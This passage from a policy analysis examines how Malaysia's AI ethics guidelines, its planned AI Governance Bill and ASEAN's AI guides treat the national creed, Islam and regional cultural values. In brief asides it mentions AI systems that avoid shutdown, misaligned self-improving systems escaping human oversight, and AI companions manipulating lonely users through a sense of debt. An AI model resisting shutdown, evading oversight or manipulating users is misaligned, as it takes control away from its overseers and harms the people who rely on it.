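MOSTI then addressed three groups of readers. Part A, for end users, lists consumer rights such as the right to have personal data deleted, to deal with a human instead of an AI system, and to go to court as a group. Part B is for policymakers, including both government bodies and companies that set rules for their suppliers. Part C, for developers, designers, technology providers and suppliers, has the most practical advice. It advises developers to check for bias, record how they built a system, and design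 an emergency shut-off in case the system behaves unexpectedly.

MOSTI compares the seven principles with the UNESCO, OECD and European texts they follow, and with British, American and Japanese documents. It also claims to draw on local and indigenous knowledge, but the bibliography lists no work on that subject and no Islamic scholarship. The acknowledgements name officials, academics, a consumer advocate and staff of companies such as Microsoft, Intel and Petronas, but no religious body.

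### Where the creed, religion and culture appear

| Part of the AIGE | Reference to the creed, religion or culture | Duty attached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preamble | Legal and cultural requirements on AI vary between cultures, especially in Malaysia | None |
| National considerations | The Rukun Negara as shared values; Islam as the official religion, with freedom to practise other faiths | Ethical guidelines must be consistent with the constitution |
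| Page matching the creed to AI principles | All five principles of the Rukun Negara | Prevent religious bias, be transparent, keep human control, respect privacy |
| Page on Islam | Islamic teaching agrees with the seven AI principles | General appeals to justice, dignity and human authority |
| Fairness principle | Religion, alongside age, gender and ethnicity | Avoid bias |
| Inclusiveness principle | The constitution and "National Principles", meaning the Rukun Negara | AI systems should benefit everyone in compliance with both |
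| Part A, end users | Belief in God as a doctrine for all Malaysians; religion as a moral compass | None beyond the usual ban on religious discrimination |
| Part B, policymakers | The constitution and the Rukun Negara | Define, interpret and amend the seven principles in line with both |
| Part C, developers | No reference to the creed or Islam | None |
| Sample code of ethics | Religious beliefs, among the characteristics that the law protects | Check hiring tools for discriminatory training data |

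A developer would not learn from Part C that the creed is relevant to AI. The inclusiveness principle applies to developers, but MOSTI explains it through ordinary measures such as designing for vulnerable groups and hiring diverse teams.

MOSTI's firmest wording is in Part B, which says that all aspects of the seven principles "must be aligned" with the constitution and the Rukun Negara, and that the constitution prevails in any conflict. Because this requirement covers definitions and amendments, it should matter to anyone drafting an AI law. But "must" has limited force in a voluntary guideline, and MOSTI gives no example of an AI rule that would satisfy the OECD but conflict with the Rukun Negara.

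### How MOSTI matched the creed to AI principles

MOSTI pairs belief in God with fairness. It says developers should take account of diverse religious perspectives and prevent algorithms from discriminating by religion. This pairing has some basis in the creed, since the official 1970 commentary on the principle of belief in God combined Islam's status as the official religion with a ban on discriminating against any citizen on religious grounds.

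The pairing could add something to Malaysian law. In 2005, in a case about an airline's dismissal of a pregnant flight attendant, the Federal Court held that the constitution's guarantee of equality protects people against the state but not against private employers. A private lender whose credit model marked down Hindu applicants might therefore not breach the constitution, but it would certainly go against the AIGE. The creed isn't needed for that result, because the fairness principle and UNESCO's Recommendation both call for the same thing without mentioning God.

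The principle of loyalty to King and country is a much weaker match for transparency. MOSTI reasons that open decision-making upholds the King's role as a symbol of unity and the constitution's emphasis on accountability. Under the same heading, it asks for AI that safeguards national security, and national security is a common reason for secrecy. A company that sells face recognition to the police could not work out from this principle whether to publish its error rates.

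Supremacy of the constitution and the rule of law share a heading that covers safety, inclusivity and human control. Here MOSTI comes closest to deriving an alignment target from the creed. It says people should keep control of AI systems and prevent autonomous actions that could violate constitutional rights or have unintended consequences. To comply, a developer might have to change how an agent behaves, for example by making it ask before it deletes a customer's records. But human control was already among the seven principles of 2022. The AIGE also describes the same three forms of human oversight as BPPT's Indonesian strategy and the European Commission's expert group.

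Finally, courtesy and morality support privacy, dignity and using AI for social good. Almost all of the seven AI principles match some part of the creed, as one would expect if MOSTI started from a finished list and looked for matches. The list was already two years old, which also suggests that MOSTI worked in this order.

One reviewer also seems to have found the relationship unclear. The published list of principles includes a comment, apparently left over from consultation, in which the reviewer asks how "these additional values" will interact with the seven AI principles. The phrase probably refers to the national and Islamic values on the preceding pages. MOSTI published the guidelines without removing or answering the comment.

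MOSTI's treatment of the creed in the AIGE is still more detailed than the one in the launch speech. According to The Edge Malaysia (2024), Fadillah linked the guidelines to the Rukun Negara through unity, which he said its five principles emphasise, but he did not explain what any single principle would require of AI. His signed foreword to the AIGE does not mention the creed and refers instead to human rights, consumer rights and international standards.

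The government's later advice no longer mentions the creed. The *Practical Guide*, which explains to public and private organisations how to apply the AIGE, lists protecting "our core values" among its aims without identifying those values. Its example of fairness is technical: organisations should use representative data, then choose algorithms that don't perpetuate existing bias.

### The page on Islam

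The AIGE's page on Islam begins from the idea that humans are *khalifah*, or vicegerents, who look after the world's resources on God's behalf. MOSTI concludes that people should keep authority over AI systems and use them to reduce waste and to enhance human abilities without replacing them. It also writes that Islam accepts technological progress but requires ethical guidance, so that AI does not "transgress Islamic boundaries".

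The page doesn't say where the boundaries are, although that phrase could have been the start of a distinctively Islamic requirement. A developer who wanted to respect the boundaries would not learn whether an image generator may depict the Prophet, or whether a chatbot may help a Muslim user choose a lottery ticket. MOSTI cites no verse, school of law or fatwa. It mentions autonomous weapons as a moral challenge on which Muslims seek guidance but doesn't provide that guidance.

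The page's one clear claim is that the seven AI principles agree with Islamic practice. This may help Muslim readers accept the guidelines. It also means that the page gives developers no duties beyond the principles themselves.

### The call for shariah guidelines

At a university conference in Pahang on 9 September 2025, almost a year after the AIGE's launch, religious affairs minister Mohd Na'im Mokhtar asked Malaysia's Islamic authorities to write shariah-compliant guidelines for AI use (Kamel, 2025, *Religious Authorities Urged To Develop Shariah Guidelines For AI Use*). He wanted technology to support religious outreach as well as the economy, and he wanted Muslims to build AI as well as use it. He named three dangers: unethical use of data, identity manipulation with deepfakes, and misleading or distorted religious content.

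Secular regulators are also concerned with data and deepfakes, but the AIGE has no rule on how an AI system should answer religious questions, such as those about prayer or divorce. Mohd Na'im described JAKIM's existing guidelines on Islamic content in new media as an essential first step. Kamel reports that he saw them as a way to keep digital content in line with the principles of *Ahl al-Sunnah wa al-Jama'ah* (Sunni Islam).

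If a regulator applied that standard to chatbots, their alignment target would include a distinctly religious requirement. A general-purpose chatbot will usually describe Sunni and Shia ways of praying side by side. Under a Sunni standard, it might have to present only the Sunni way as correct, at least to Muslims in Malaysia, where the religious authorities have long opposed the spread of Shia teaching. No secular principle of accuracy or fairness would lead to that rule, and fairness between religious groups would probably count against it.

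Mohd Na'im did not propose such a rule for chatbots, and the bodies he was addressing could not easily impose one. JAKIM can publish advice. A state can gazette a fatwa, which binds Muslims in that state, but under the Federal Court's 2025 judgment on SIS Forum it does not bind companies. Fifteen months after his speech, Anwar asked jurists for guidance on new technology at a meeting of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy that JAKIM helped to host, so the government evidently still regarded the religious questions as open.

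### Does the AIGE leave a gap for Muslims?

In *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence from the Quranic Perspective*, Ariff and Siren of Universiti Malaya's Academy of Islamic Studies argue that Malaysia still has too few guidelines aligned with Islamic principles, even though it has the AIGE and Islam is the religion of the Federation. They also criticize writers on AI ethics for working mostly from secular or human rights frameworks and paying little attention to the Quran.

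Ariff and Siren take UNESCO's ten principles and look for verses that support each. For privacy, they cite a verse that forbids spying and backbiting (49:12) and two that tell believers not to enter another person's house without permission (24:27–28). They compare the house to personal data, which an AI system should not access without consent. For "do no harm", they cite a verse telling believers to spend in God's way and not to throw themselves into destruction (2:195). For governance that involves many groups, they cite the passage in which God tells the angels that he will place a human authority on earth and the angels question him (2:30).

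The ban on spying applies quite directly to surveillance, but the angels' question must be read very loosely to cover consultation with software companies. The method is also limited because it starts from UNESCO's list and can only find Islamic support for what UNESCO already recommends. It can't identify a duty that UNESCO missed, which Ariff and Siren would need to show that the AIGE's content is inadequate for Muslims.

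The Quranic verse on spying addresses a gap in Malaysian law. As MOSTI explains, the Personal Data Protection Act covers personal data only in commercial transactions. The Quranic ban has no such limit, so a guideline based on it could also restrict surveillance by the state. But UNESCO's Recommendation already rejects mass surveillance, so Malaysia could close this gap without an Islamic guideline.

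A stronger case for a gap would start from questions that only believers face, such as whether Muslims should rely on a chatbot's calculation of inheritance shares or whether an AI-written sermon is acceptable at Friday prayers. The AIGE doesn't help with these questions, and citing verses in favour of transparency wouldn't either.

### The case for shared terms

About 64 per cent of Malaysians were Muslim at the 2020 census, and most of the rest were Buddhist, Christian or Hindu. A national guideline therefore has to be usable by both Buddhist and Muslim engineers. Engineers of either religion can test whether a lending model treats religious groups differently, but they need a list of Islamic boundaries to test whether it stays within them. Buddhist engineers also have no duty under Islamic law to observe those boundaries. MOSTI presents the Rukun Negara as common ground for Malaysians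 of every ethnicity and religion, which is presumably why it gave the creed priority over its page on Islam.

Ariff and Siren unintentionally strengthen this argument. If the Quran supports all ten of UNESCO's principles, the government can state them in secular language with little loss to Muslims, and other citizens can accept them without adopting a theology.

Shared terms have drawbacks, however. Not all Malaysians accept the creed's first principle, belief in God. A text that everyone can accept will also tend to leave out what matters to only one community, such as the questions about inheritance and sermons.

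Malaysia already handles this in finance. Under a 2009 statute, the rulings of the central bank's Shariah Advisory Council bind Islamic banks but not conventional banking. Parliament could treat AI similarly, with a general law for everyone and a religious standard for products that companies choose to sell as Islamic, such as the Malaysian chatbot NurAI. MOSTI has invited each sector to write its own guidelines, so a voluntary version of this arrangement could start immediately. The religious standard could be far more specific than the AIGE's page on Islam because it would not have to suit everyone.

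### The AI Governance Bill

The bill is a better test than the AIGE of whether the creed affects regulation, because it will bind companies if parliament passes it. According to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026), the bill will cover AI systems throughout their life cycle and the people and companies that develop and deploy them. MOSTI had already concluded in the AIGE that AI falls under the Federal List in the constitution, which would leave AI regulation to parliament rather than to the states and their Islamic authorities.

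Gobind, the digital minister, explained the bill's approach to accountability in parliament on 24 June 2026. According to Astro Awani, he said that AI has neither legal personality nor human moral responsibility, so responsibility must rest with whoever develops, provides, operates or uses the system. He wanted that responsibility to run from development to withdrawal, because a safe system can become risky when someone modifies it, connects it to other systems or uses it on a different group of people. He argued in legal terms, although a jurist could have made the point about moral responsibility in Islamic terms.

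Gobind also said the bill would supplement existing laws and leave crime, consumer protection and intellectual property to the agencies that already deal with them. The government preferred measures that reduce the risk of harm beforehand and did not intend to control directly what AI systems produce. It was considering a regulatory sandbox, in which developers could test systems under supervision before releasing them widely. Two days earlier, Gobind had described the bill as a preventive layer on top of existing laws against deepfakes and other synthetic content, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026).

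The ministry has been more specific about chatbots and apps aimed at children than about the stricter controls planned for high-risk systems. Developers of the children's products will have to build in safety from the start, assess risks regularly and filter out harmful content, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026).

The content filters seem inconsistent with Gobind's assurance in June, because a filter controls what a system produces. Of the announced duties, filtering is also the most likely to set an alignment target, because a developer would have to train or restrict the chatbot until it stopped giving children certain answers. If the bill defines harmful content as only violence, sex and self-harm, the duty will resemble child safety rules elsewhere. If regulators extend the definition to content that offends a religion or contradicts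 official Islamic teaching, which the announcement did not do, Malaysian chatbots would have to behave differently from those in most other countries.

On 24 November Gobind discussed AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Xinhua reports that he was worried about children becoming emotionally dependent on them, and that the government was working on crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk areas. Incident reports would help officials spot patterns of harm and adjust the safeguards. The Health Ministry would deal with mental health, and the women, family and community ministry with social protection. Gobind's list of partners did not include JAKIM, although religious authorities might well have views on emotional dependence on a machine.

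The timetable has slipped a little. In September Gobind still thought he might table the bill that quarter, or by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By October he expected to table it in early 2027. Until he does, most evidence about its contents comes from ministers' statements, and a preamble that invokes the Rukun Negara remains quite possible.

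### The AI Code of Ethics and the safety institute

The Digital Ministry is also preparing an AI Code of Ethics (AICE), a technical safety initiative called MY-AISafe and a standards platform called MY-AI Standards. Gobind told parliament in October that these would support the bill with guidance and safety testing, Astro Awani reports. While discussing AI systems that avoid shutdown, he gave preserving national sovereignty as the reason for strengthening AI ethics and safety. He did not cite the Rukun Negara, although its principle of loyalty to King and country would have fit.

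The AICE is probably the most likely place for the Rukun Negara to reappear. In the AIGE, MOSTI distinguishes broad AI principles from a code of ethics, which gives a profession or industry more detailed rules, may include disciplinary measures and may eventually become law. The rules in the AIGE's sample code are ordinary, such as that companies should tell employees when they use AI in the workplace, test systems in constrained environments before deployment, and keep people able to change a system's behaviour where a decision needs human empathy. If the ministry wants the AICE to reflect the Rukun Negara, it will have to turn principles such as courtesy into rules specific enough to show whether a company has broken them.

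The Malaysia AI Safety Institute will have a more technical job. According to Xinhua, Gobind said that it would belong to AI Malaysia, a government body for AI expertise, and would research, test and assess safety risks and develop evaluation methods and standards for the sectors that need them. Its choice of tests could matter more to developers than any statement of national values. If it measured how accurately chatbots quote the Quran in Malay and whether they insult any of the country's religions, companies would have a reason to improve on both.

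## Cultural difference and communal values in ASEAN's AI guides

MOSTI built part of the AIGE around a national creed. ASEAN's two AI guides are based on a looser idea, that companies should respect the norms and cultures of the countries where they operate. The first, from February 2024, covers traditional AI, such as systems that score loan applicants or recommend products. The second, from January 2025, covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

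### How the 2024 guide works

ASEAN wrote the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* mainly for developers, who design or build AI, and deployers, who put it to use. Its seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. Under human-centricity, the broadest principle, companies should pursue human well-being and avoid dark patterns, which are design tricks that push users into choices they would not otherwise make.

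Most of the practical advice is about risk. Before collecting data or building a model, a deployer should settle what the system is for, then estimate how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. The deployer should also ask how many people the system could affect, whether the harm is reversible, and whether a person could realistically supervise. The answers determine how closely people should be involved:

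- **Human-in-the-loop:** the system recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor uses an AI prediction in making a diagnosis.
- **Human-over-the-loop:** the system acts while a person watches and can take over, like the driver of a partly automated car.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system acts with no option of human override, as when a shop's algorithm chooses which products to show.

Systems with a high probability and severity of harm generally belong in the first group. ASEAN warns that even in this group, people who get used to approving a system's output may miss its occasional errors.

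BPPT and MOSTI adopted a European expert group's forms of oversight, which all include human override. ASEAN's version instead follows Singapore's 2020 framework for companies, which has the same three categories, grid of probability and severity, and four areas of advice. The ASEAN guide has no class of prohibited uses, unlike Indonesia's draft regulation and the European Union's AI Act.

### What ASEAN asks companies to do about culture

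| Passage | Wording | Who should act | What they should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, introduction | AI decisions should be "aligned with national and corporate values, as well as broader ethical and social norms" | Nobody in particular | No step attached |
| 2024, risk assessment | "consider the unique local norms and values in different countries when assessing risks" | Deployers | Take local norms into account in the risk assessment |
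| 2024, risk assessment | "take steps to ensure that the views of different cultures are respected" | Deployers | Unspecified steps |
| 2024, data | "enough data relevant to their language(s), region, and industries" | Developers and deployers | Choose suitable training data |
| 2025, testing | "open, regionally representative benchmarks reflective of ASEAN's languages, cultures, and values" | ASEAN policymakers | Support the development of tests |

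The wording in the introduction serves only as a reason for having a guide, although it sounds like an alignment target. It also puts corporate values beside national ones. Later, ASEAN says that corporate values should guide the risk assessment and that those values "may reflect" the norms of the region. A company could therefore follow the advice by consulting its own code of conduct.

In a more practical passage on risk assessment, ASEAN observes that a product or topic that is harmless in one country may offend people in another, though it gives no examples. Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant across the region. Suggesting wine with dinner is harmless in Manila, but Brunei bans the sale of alcohol, so the company would rate the risk higher there. It could then change the system's behavior by filtering the suggestions, or leave the behavior unchanged and either have an employee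 review the suggestions or keep the assistant out of the country.

This advice also has a precedent in Singapore's 2020 framework, which told companies working in several countries to consider differences in social norms and gave gaming advertisements as an example. ASEAN's wording on culture therefore probably comes more from ordinary business compliance than from any theory of Asian ethics.

### The expanded guide and alignment research

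ASEAN wrote the expanded guide for regional policymakers and recommends that member states apply it voluntarily. The guide keeps the seven principles and adds recommendations in nine areas, including data, incident reporting and testing. It presents culture mostly as a technical problem. Developers train generative models largely on internet text, where some languages and communities hardly appear, so the models may represent those groups badly. ASEAN recommends sharing datasets and cites Thai, Vietnamese and regional language models as early efforts.

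The case for regional tests is strong. ASEAN mentions a set of 23,679 prompts for measuring fairness, which covers profession, gender, race, religious belief and political ideology, and a set of more than 100,000 prompts for measuring toxic language. Researchers built both from English text, so neither would show whether a chatbot insults someone in Khmer.

ASEAN recommends benchmarks that reflect the region's values. Many benchmarks consist of questions with approved answers, but ASEAN does not say who would approve them. A benchmark for values is harder to write than one for language. Linguists can settle whether a Malay sentence is grammatical, but somebody has to decide what a chatbot should say when a daughter asks whether she may marry against her father's wishes.

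The guide has a short chapter on safety and alignment research. In it, ASEAN acknowledges that experts still debate how to guarantee a system's behaviour and that the effects of many systems are poorly understood. It proposes to bring researchers together, help national AI safety institutes avoid duplicating work, and identify priorities for the region. Elsewhere in the guide, ASEAN describes misalignment as the long-term risk that self-improving systems working without human oversight might pursue goals in ways that harm human interests. In January 2025, it reported a broad consensus that current technology could not escape human control. In October 2026, Gobind told Malaysia's parliament about systems that avoided shutdown.

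Neither passage mentions culture. ASEAN addresses regional values through data and testing, and treats alignment as protecting human interests in general. One training method it names, Constitutional AI, has an AI model judge answers against criteria that people supply. Those criteria could include regional values, but ASEAN cites the method only as a way to reduce unsafe output.

### Accuracy and obedience

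The word "culture" covers two different demands on an AI system. The first is accuracy about local languages and customs, such as correctly describing how a Javanese wedding proceeds. The second is compliance with local norms, which means avoiding statements that local people or their government find unacceptable. More training data in local languages helps with accuracy but doesn't settle the question of norms.

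Local custom and national norms conflict in the case of the Bugis, a mostly Muslim people of South Sulawesi in Indonesia. Bugis tradition recognises five genders, including the *bissu*, ritual specialists who combine male and female qualities. In 2016, Indonesia's broadcasting commission told television stations not to show men who dress or behave like women. If a regulator extended that norm to chatbots, one that accurately and fully described the *bissu* and illustrated their ceremonies would violate it.

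A company following the ASEAN guide would not know whether its chatbot should describe the *bissu*, because the national norm and the Bugis tradition are both local. Respect for "the views of different cultures" seems to favour describing the tradition, while considering the norms of each country might favour silence. The chatbot could describe the tradition and add that many Indonesian officials and religious leaders disapprove of it. That would be accurate, but it would not satisfy an official who wanted the topic left out.

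Regulators could reasonably require AI systems to describe local customs accurately without requiring them to follow those customs. Speakers of the local language can check a description, and people who dislike a custom can still agree that the description is right. If systems had to follow local norms, an authority would have to decide which norms count.

### Later agreements

ASEAN's digital ministers approved the expanded guide together with a Responsible AI Roadmap, according to ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*. At their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, the member states then adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network. ASEAN (2025) begins the declaration by reaffirming a shared interest in AI's potential and in mitigating its risks.

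The network is voluntary (Digital Policy Alert, *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*). It is meant to pool expertise and guide policy in support of existing ASEAN bodies, including the working group on AI governance (CADE Project, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*). Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had made the network one of its priority economic projects (MyDIGITAL, *MALAYSIA CHAMPIONS THE ASEAN AI SAFETY NETWORK TO ADVANCE AI SAFETY*, 2025). Gobind announced that the secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). The network would be well suited to host the regional benchmarks that ASEAN recommended.

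Ministers signed a treaty on digital trade, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, on 14 November 2026, and ASEAN expects it to enter into force early in 2027 (Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026)). Unlike the guides, the treaty will be binding, but it is unlikely to include detailed rules on how AI systems behave, because ASEAN's 2023 plan for the negotiations listed AI among emerging topics for cooperation.

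At the summits in Manila over the next three days, leaders adopted or approved at least 150 documents in fields that included AI, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN đang định hình tương lai khu vực* (2026). EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) reports that Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership on 17 November to look for ways to address emerging AI vulnerabilities.

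Other statements in Manila were only appeals. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the region to develop AI responsibly and called for developing countries to have a stronger voice in setting the rules (Silvestre, *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*, 2026). Malaysia called for more cooperation with China on safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, plans to promote wider use of AI and easier cross-border data flows (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). Officials have explained these plans in terms of safety, trade and development rather than shared values.

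### Five communal concepts

Scholars who want a more distinctly Southeast Asian foundation for AI ethics can build on something better than the phrase "local norms". Five concepts come up often: *gotong royong*, *musyawarah*, *budi*, *adab* and *kapwa*. None of them appears in the 2024 guide's principles and governance advice or in the expanded guide's recommendations.

*Gotong royong* is mutual help and shared work, as when neighbours repair a road without pay and expect help in return. In AI, it mostly concerns who contributes and who benefits. Villagers who recorded their language for a model, for example, might expect to use the model for free. It could also shape how an assistant behaves, such as by leading it to divide the work of a flood clean-up fairly among households, even if the person asking for the plan wanted to do less. The concept has official standing in Indonesia through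 Sukarno's account of Pancasila, but the communications ministry left it out of the nine values in Circular 9.

*Musyawarah*, or deliberation towards consensus, provides the most distinctive alignment target of the five. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of alternative answers. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A, which the other 30 find insulting, while all 100 could accept answer B. *Musyawarah* favours B, whereas training on majority preference favours A. However, B may be bland, and any group can block an answer by taking offence.

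Researchers at Google DeepMind tested something similar in Britain with more than 5,700 people. In the experiments, published in 2024, a language model drafted statements meant to win broad support within small groups, and participants preferred them to human mediators' statements 56 per cent of the time. The researchers named the system after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, so a developer can evidently reach this target without a Southeast Asian concept. ASEAN has long used the words *musyawarah* and *mufakat* (consensus) for its own decision-making, and a related word appears in the fourth principle of Pancasila, but no ASEAN recommendation on AI applies the idea to how a model should answer.

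*Budi* is a Malay word for refined character, combining good sense with kindness. A chatbot with *budi* would correct an elderly user's mistake without humiliating him. The concept also includes *hutang budi*, a debt of gratitude for a kindness. A badly designed AI companion could exploit this sense of debt by making a lonely user feel that leaving would be ungrateful. ASEAN's advice against dark patterns already covers this kind of manipulation.

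*Adab*, a word from Arabic, means right conduct. The Malaysian philosopher Syed Muhammad Naquib al-Attas explained it as recognising the proper place of each person and thing. An AI system that followed *adab* would have to use the right forms of address, which matters in Javanese because the wrong speech level can offend. A chatbot might also have to admit that it is no substitute for a religious teacher, and MUI gave a similar warning in July 2026. Taken too far, *adab* could make a system defer to rank and avoid a student's awkward question about a minister. The nearest official wording for both *budi* and *adab* is "courtesy and morality" in the Rukun Negara. MOSTI used this phrase in the AIGE to support privacy and dignity rather than polite speech.

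The Filipino word *kapwa* is usually translated as "others", but the psychologist Virgilio Enriquez, who made it central to Filipino psychology in the 1970s, argued that it means an identity shared by the self and others. Some online lenders in the Philippines have shamed borrowers by messaging their relatives and friends. An AI debt collector guided by *kapwa* would not do this, because the borrower's humiliation would count as everyone's concern.

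The same concept becomes a problem if a chatbot speaks as though it too were *kapwa*. Users might find this warm and natural, but ASEAN lists anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in a machine, among the six main risks of generative AI. ASEAN's principle of human-centricity is the closest official equivalent to *kapwa*, but it covers benefit and harm, not shared identity.

### The "Asian values" objection

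Communal concepts have a political history that should make regulators cautious. In Bangkok in 1993, Asian governments declared that human rights were universal but should be considered in light of national and regional particularities and different cultural and religious backgrounds. Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew and Malaysia's Mahathir Mohamad went further, arguing that Asian societies put the community and public order ahead of the individual. Critics replied that this argument came from rulers, and that the rights in question protected citizens from those rulers. Singapore and Malaysia both allowed detention without trial at the time.

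Governments have used *gotong royong* in this way. Sukarno dissolved Indonesia's elected parliament in 1960 and named its appointed replacement after the concept. The anthropologist John Bowen argued in 1986 that the Indonesian state had presented *gotong royong* as timeless village custom partly to obtain cheap labour for its own projects. An official could easily appeal to the same concept when asking citizens to hand over their health records.

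Some of the strongest criticism came from Asians. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 1997 that Asia contains too many traditions to have one set of values, and that some of those traditions prize tolerance and freedom. He also pointed out that there was little evidence that authoritarian rule helps economies grow. Anwar Ibrahim, then Mahathir's deputy and now prime minister, called it shameful to use Asian values as an excuse for autocracy. Non-governmental organisations from across the region rejected cultural practices that violate human rights at a meeting in Bangkok in 1993.

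Critics of the governments sometimes oversimplified their defenders' arguments. The Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan, one such defender, accepted that every state must respect some core rights, such as freedom from torture, but thought that Western governments were presenting disputed political preferences as universal. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor proposed a middle position, in which people can agree on what to forbid for different reasons. Thai Buddhists, for example, might defend human rights through the principle of non-violence.

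Taylor's proposal suits AI rules fairly well, since it lets Filipinos appeal to *kapwa* and Malaysians to *adab* in defending the same ban on shaming debtors. However, it supports additional reasons for shared duties without justifying weaker duties. Citizens can also use communal concepts to challenge the state. For example, villagers could cite *musyawarah* to demand a hearing before the police install face recognition cameras. It therefore matters whether an appeal to culture increases or reduces protection for the people affected by AI.

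The 2024 guide is open to the objection because ASEAN refers to national values without saying who defines them. If local opinion held that women should not drive trucks, a hiring system could respect that norm only by discriminating. ASEAN doesn't say whether local norms or fairness should prevail, but its wording favours fairness, because deployers should "consider" local norms while AI systems "should not result in" unfair discrimination. The guide would be better if it stated directly that fairness prevails.

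### Borrowed rules and public opinion

Research on norm diffusion, the spread of rules and ideas between countries, helps explain why ASEAN combined international principles with deference to local norms. In the best-known study of the region, published in 2004, the political scientist Amitav Acharya compared two foreign ideas that reached ASEAN in the 1990s. Members accepted regional security talks after adapting them to ASEAN's informal habits. They rejected a Thai proposal to discuss one another's internal affairs more openly, because it threatened the rule against interference. Acharya concluded that outside norms succeed when local actors can reshape them to fit their existing beliefs.

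The AI guide fits this pattern. ASEAN referred to UNESCO's Recommendation and the European Commission's ethics guidelines while drafting it, but made adoption voluntary and gave national law precedence. In October 2023 Reuters reported that European officials had been urging Asian governments to follow the EU's stricter approach, and that ASEAN had sent its draft to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. So respect for cultural difference may partly be a polite form of non-interference, and it also suited companies that did not want binding rules. But Acharya's evidence comes from two cases in security diplomacy, and the guide's close match with Singapore's framework suggests the simpler explanation that one member had a finished text the others could accept.

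Public opinion gives ASEAN's governments little reason to hurry. In spring 2024 Ipsos surveyed about 23,700 adults in 32 countries and asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In Indonesia 80 per cent agreed, as did 77 per cent in Thailand, compared with 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. Ipsos polled roughly 500 people online in each of the two Southeast Asian countries, and warns that its samples there are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The question also measures perceived risk poorly, since someone can expect large benefits from AI and still fear losing control of it.

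There is some evidence that moral preferences about machines vary by region. The Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories by the time its creators published the results in 2018. Players in a group of countries that included Indonesia and Japan had a much weaker preference for sparing the young over the old than players elsewhere. That is consistent with the respect for elders that *adab* demands, although the players chose to take part and were mostly young men. The researchers did not ask players whether they wanted AI systems to follow local norms. ASEAN would need to know this before it could fairly describe a benchmark as reflecting the region's values.

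## The objectives of Islamic law as a test for AI systems

MOSTI's page on Islam in the AIGE warns against crossing Islamic boundaries but doesn't say where they are. Islamic jurists have a method for questions that scripture doesn't settle, starting from maqasid al-shariah, the objectives of Islamic law. If God gave the law for people's benefit, as most classical jurists held, a jurist can judge something new by whether it protects or damages the goods the law exists to protect.

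### Five goods and three ranks

Abu Hamid al-Ghazali (1058–1111), a Persian jurist and theologian, named five such goods: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. He called anything that protects them *maslahah* (benefit) and anything that damages them harm. According to *A Utilitarian Islamic Jurist* (2025), this was apparently the first concrete legal definition of maslahah. It is narrower than the everyday idea of benefit because al-Ghazali meant protecting the purposes of the law, not giving people whatever they want.

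Abu Ishaq al-Shatibi (1320–1388), who worked in Granada, developed the most influential classical theory. He didn't rest the five goods on any single verse but inferred them from many texts that point the same way. He also sorted benefits into three ranks:

- **Necessities:** without these, people die or society falls into chaos.
- **Needs:** these remove hardship, but people can survive without them.
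- **Refinements:** these make life more decent or pleasant.

*Maqāṣidī Models for an "Islamic" Medical Ethics* (Padela, 2022) illustrates the ranks with food. Saving someone from starvation is a necessity, a balanced diet is a need, and good table manners are a refinement. When food is scarce, keeping people from going hungry takes priority over nutrition and etiquette.

The five goods can also conflict. Al-Shatibi put religion first and life second, so someone in fear of death may steal. He left the order of intellect, lineage and property unclear. This would matter for a homework app that raised pupils' later earnings but weakened their reasoning, because property and intellect would then conflict.

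### Weighing benefit and harm

Jurists divide benefits into those that scripture recognises, those it rejects and those it leaves undetermined. Most questions about AI concern undetermined benefits, because no verse mentions uses such as credit scoring. Zulkepli, Harun and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Finance*, explain that undetermined benefits must agree with the five goods. They also cite the Syrian scholar al-Buti, who compared benefits by their rank, how many people they reach and how certain they are.

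Under a well-known legal maxim, preventing harm comes before securing benefit. In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) apply it to an AI system that improves education but might expose children to harmful content. In their view, protecting the children takes priority, even if that means giving up the improvement.

Classical jurists did not take the maxim literally. A literal reading would forbid surgery, because every operation does some harm. Al-Shatibi thought that nothing in this world is purely good, so something counts as a worldly benefit if its good outweighs its harm. The thirteenth-century jurist Ibn Abd al-Salam likewise allowed people to pursue a benefit that clearly outweighs the accompanying harm. The maxim is most useful when the benefit and harm are close or the harm is greater.

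### Utilitarianism and rights

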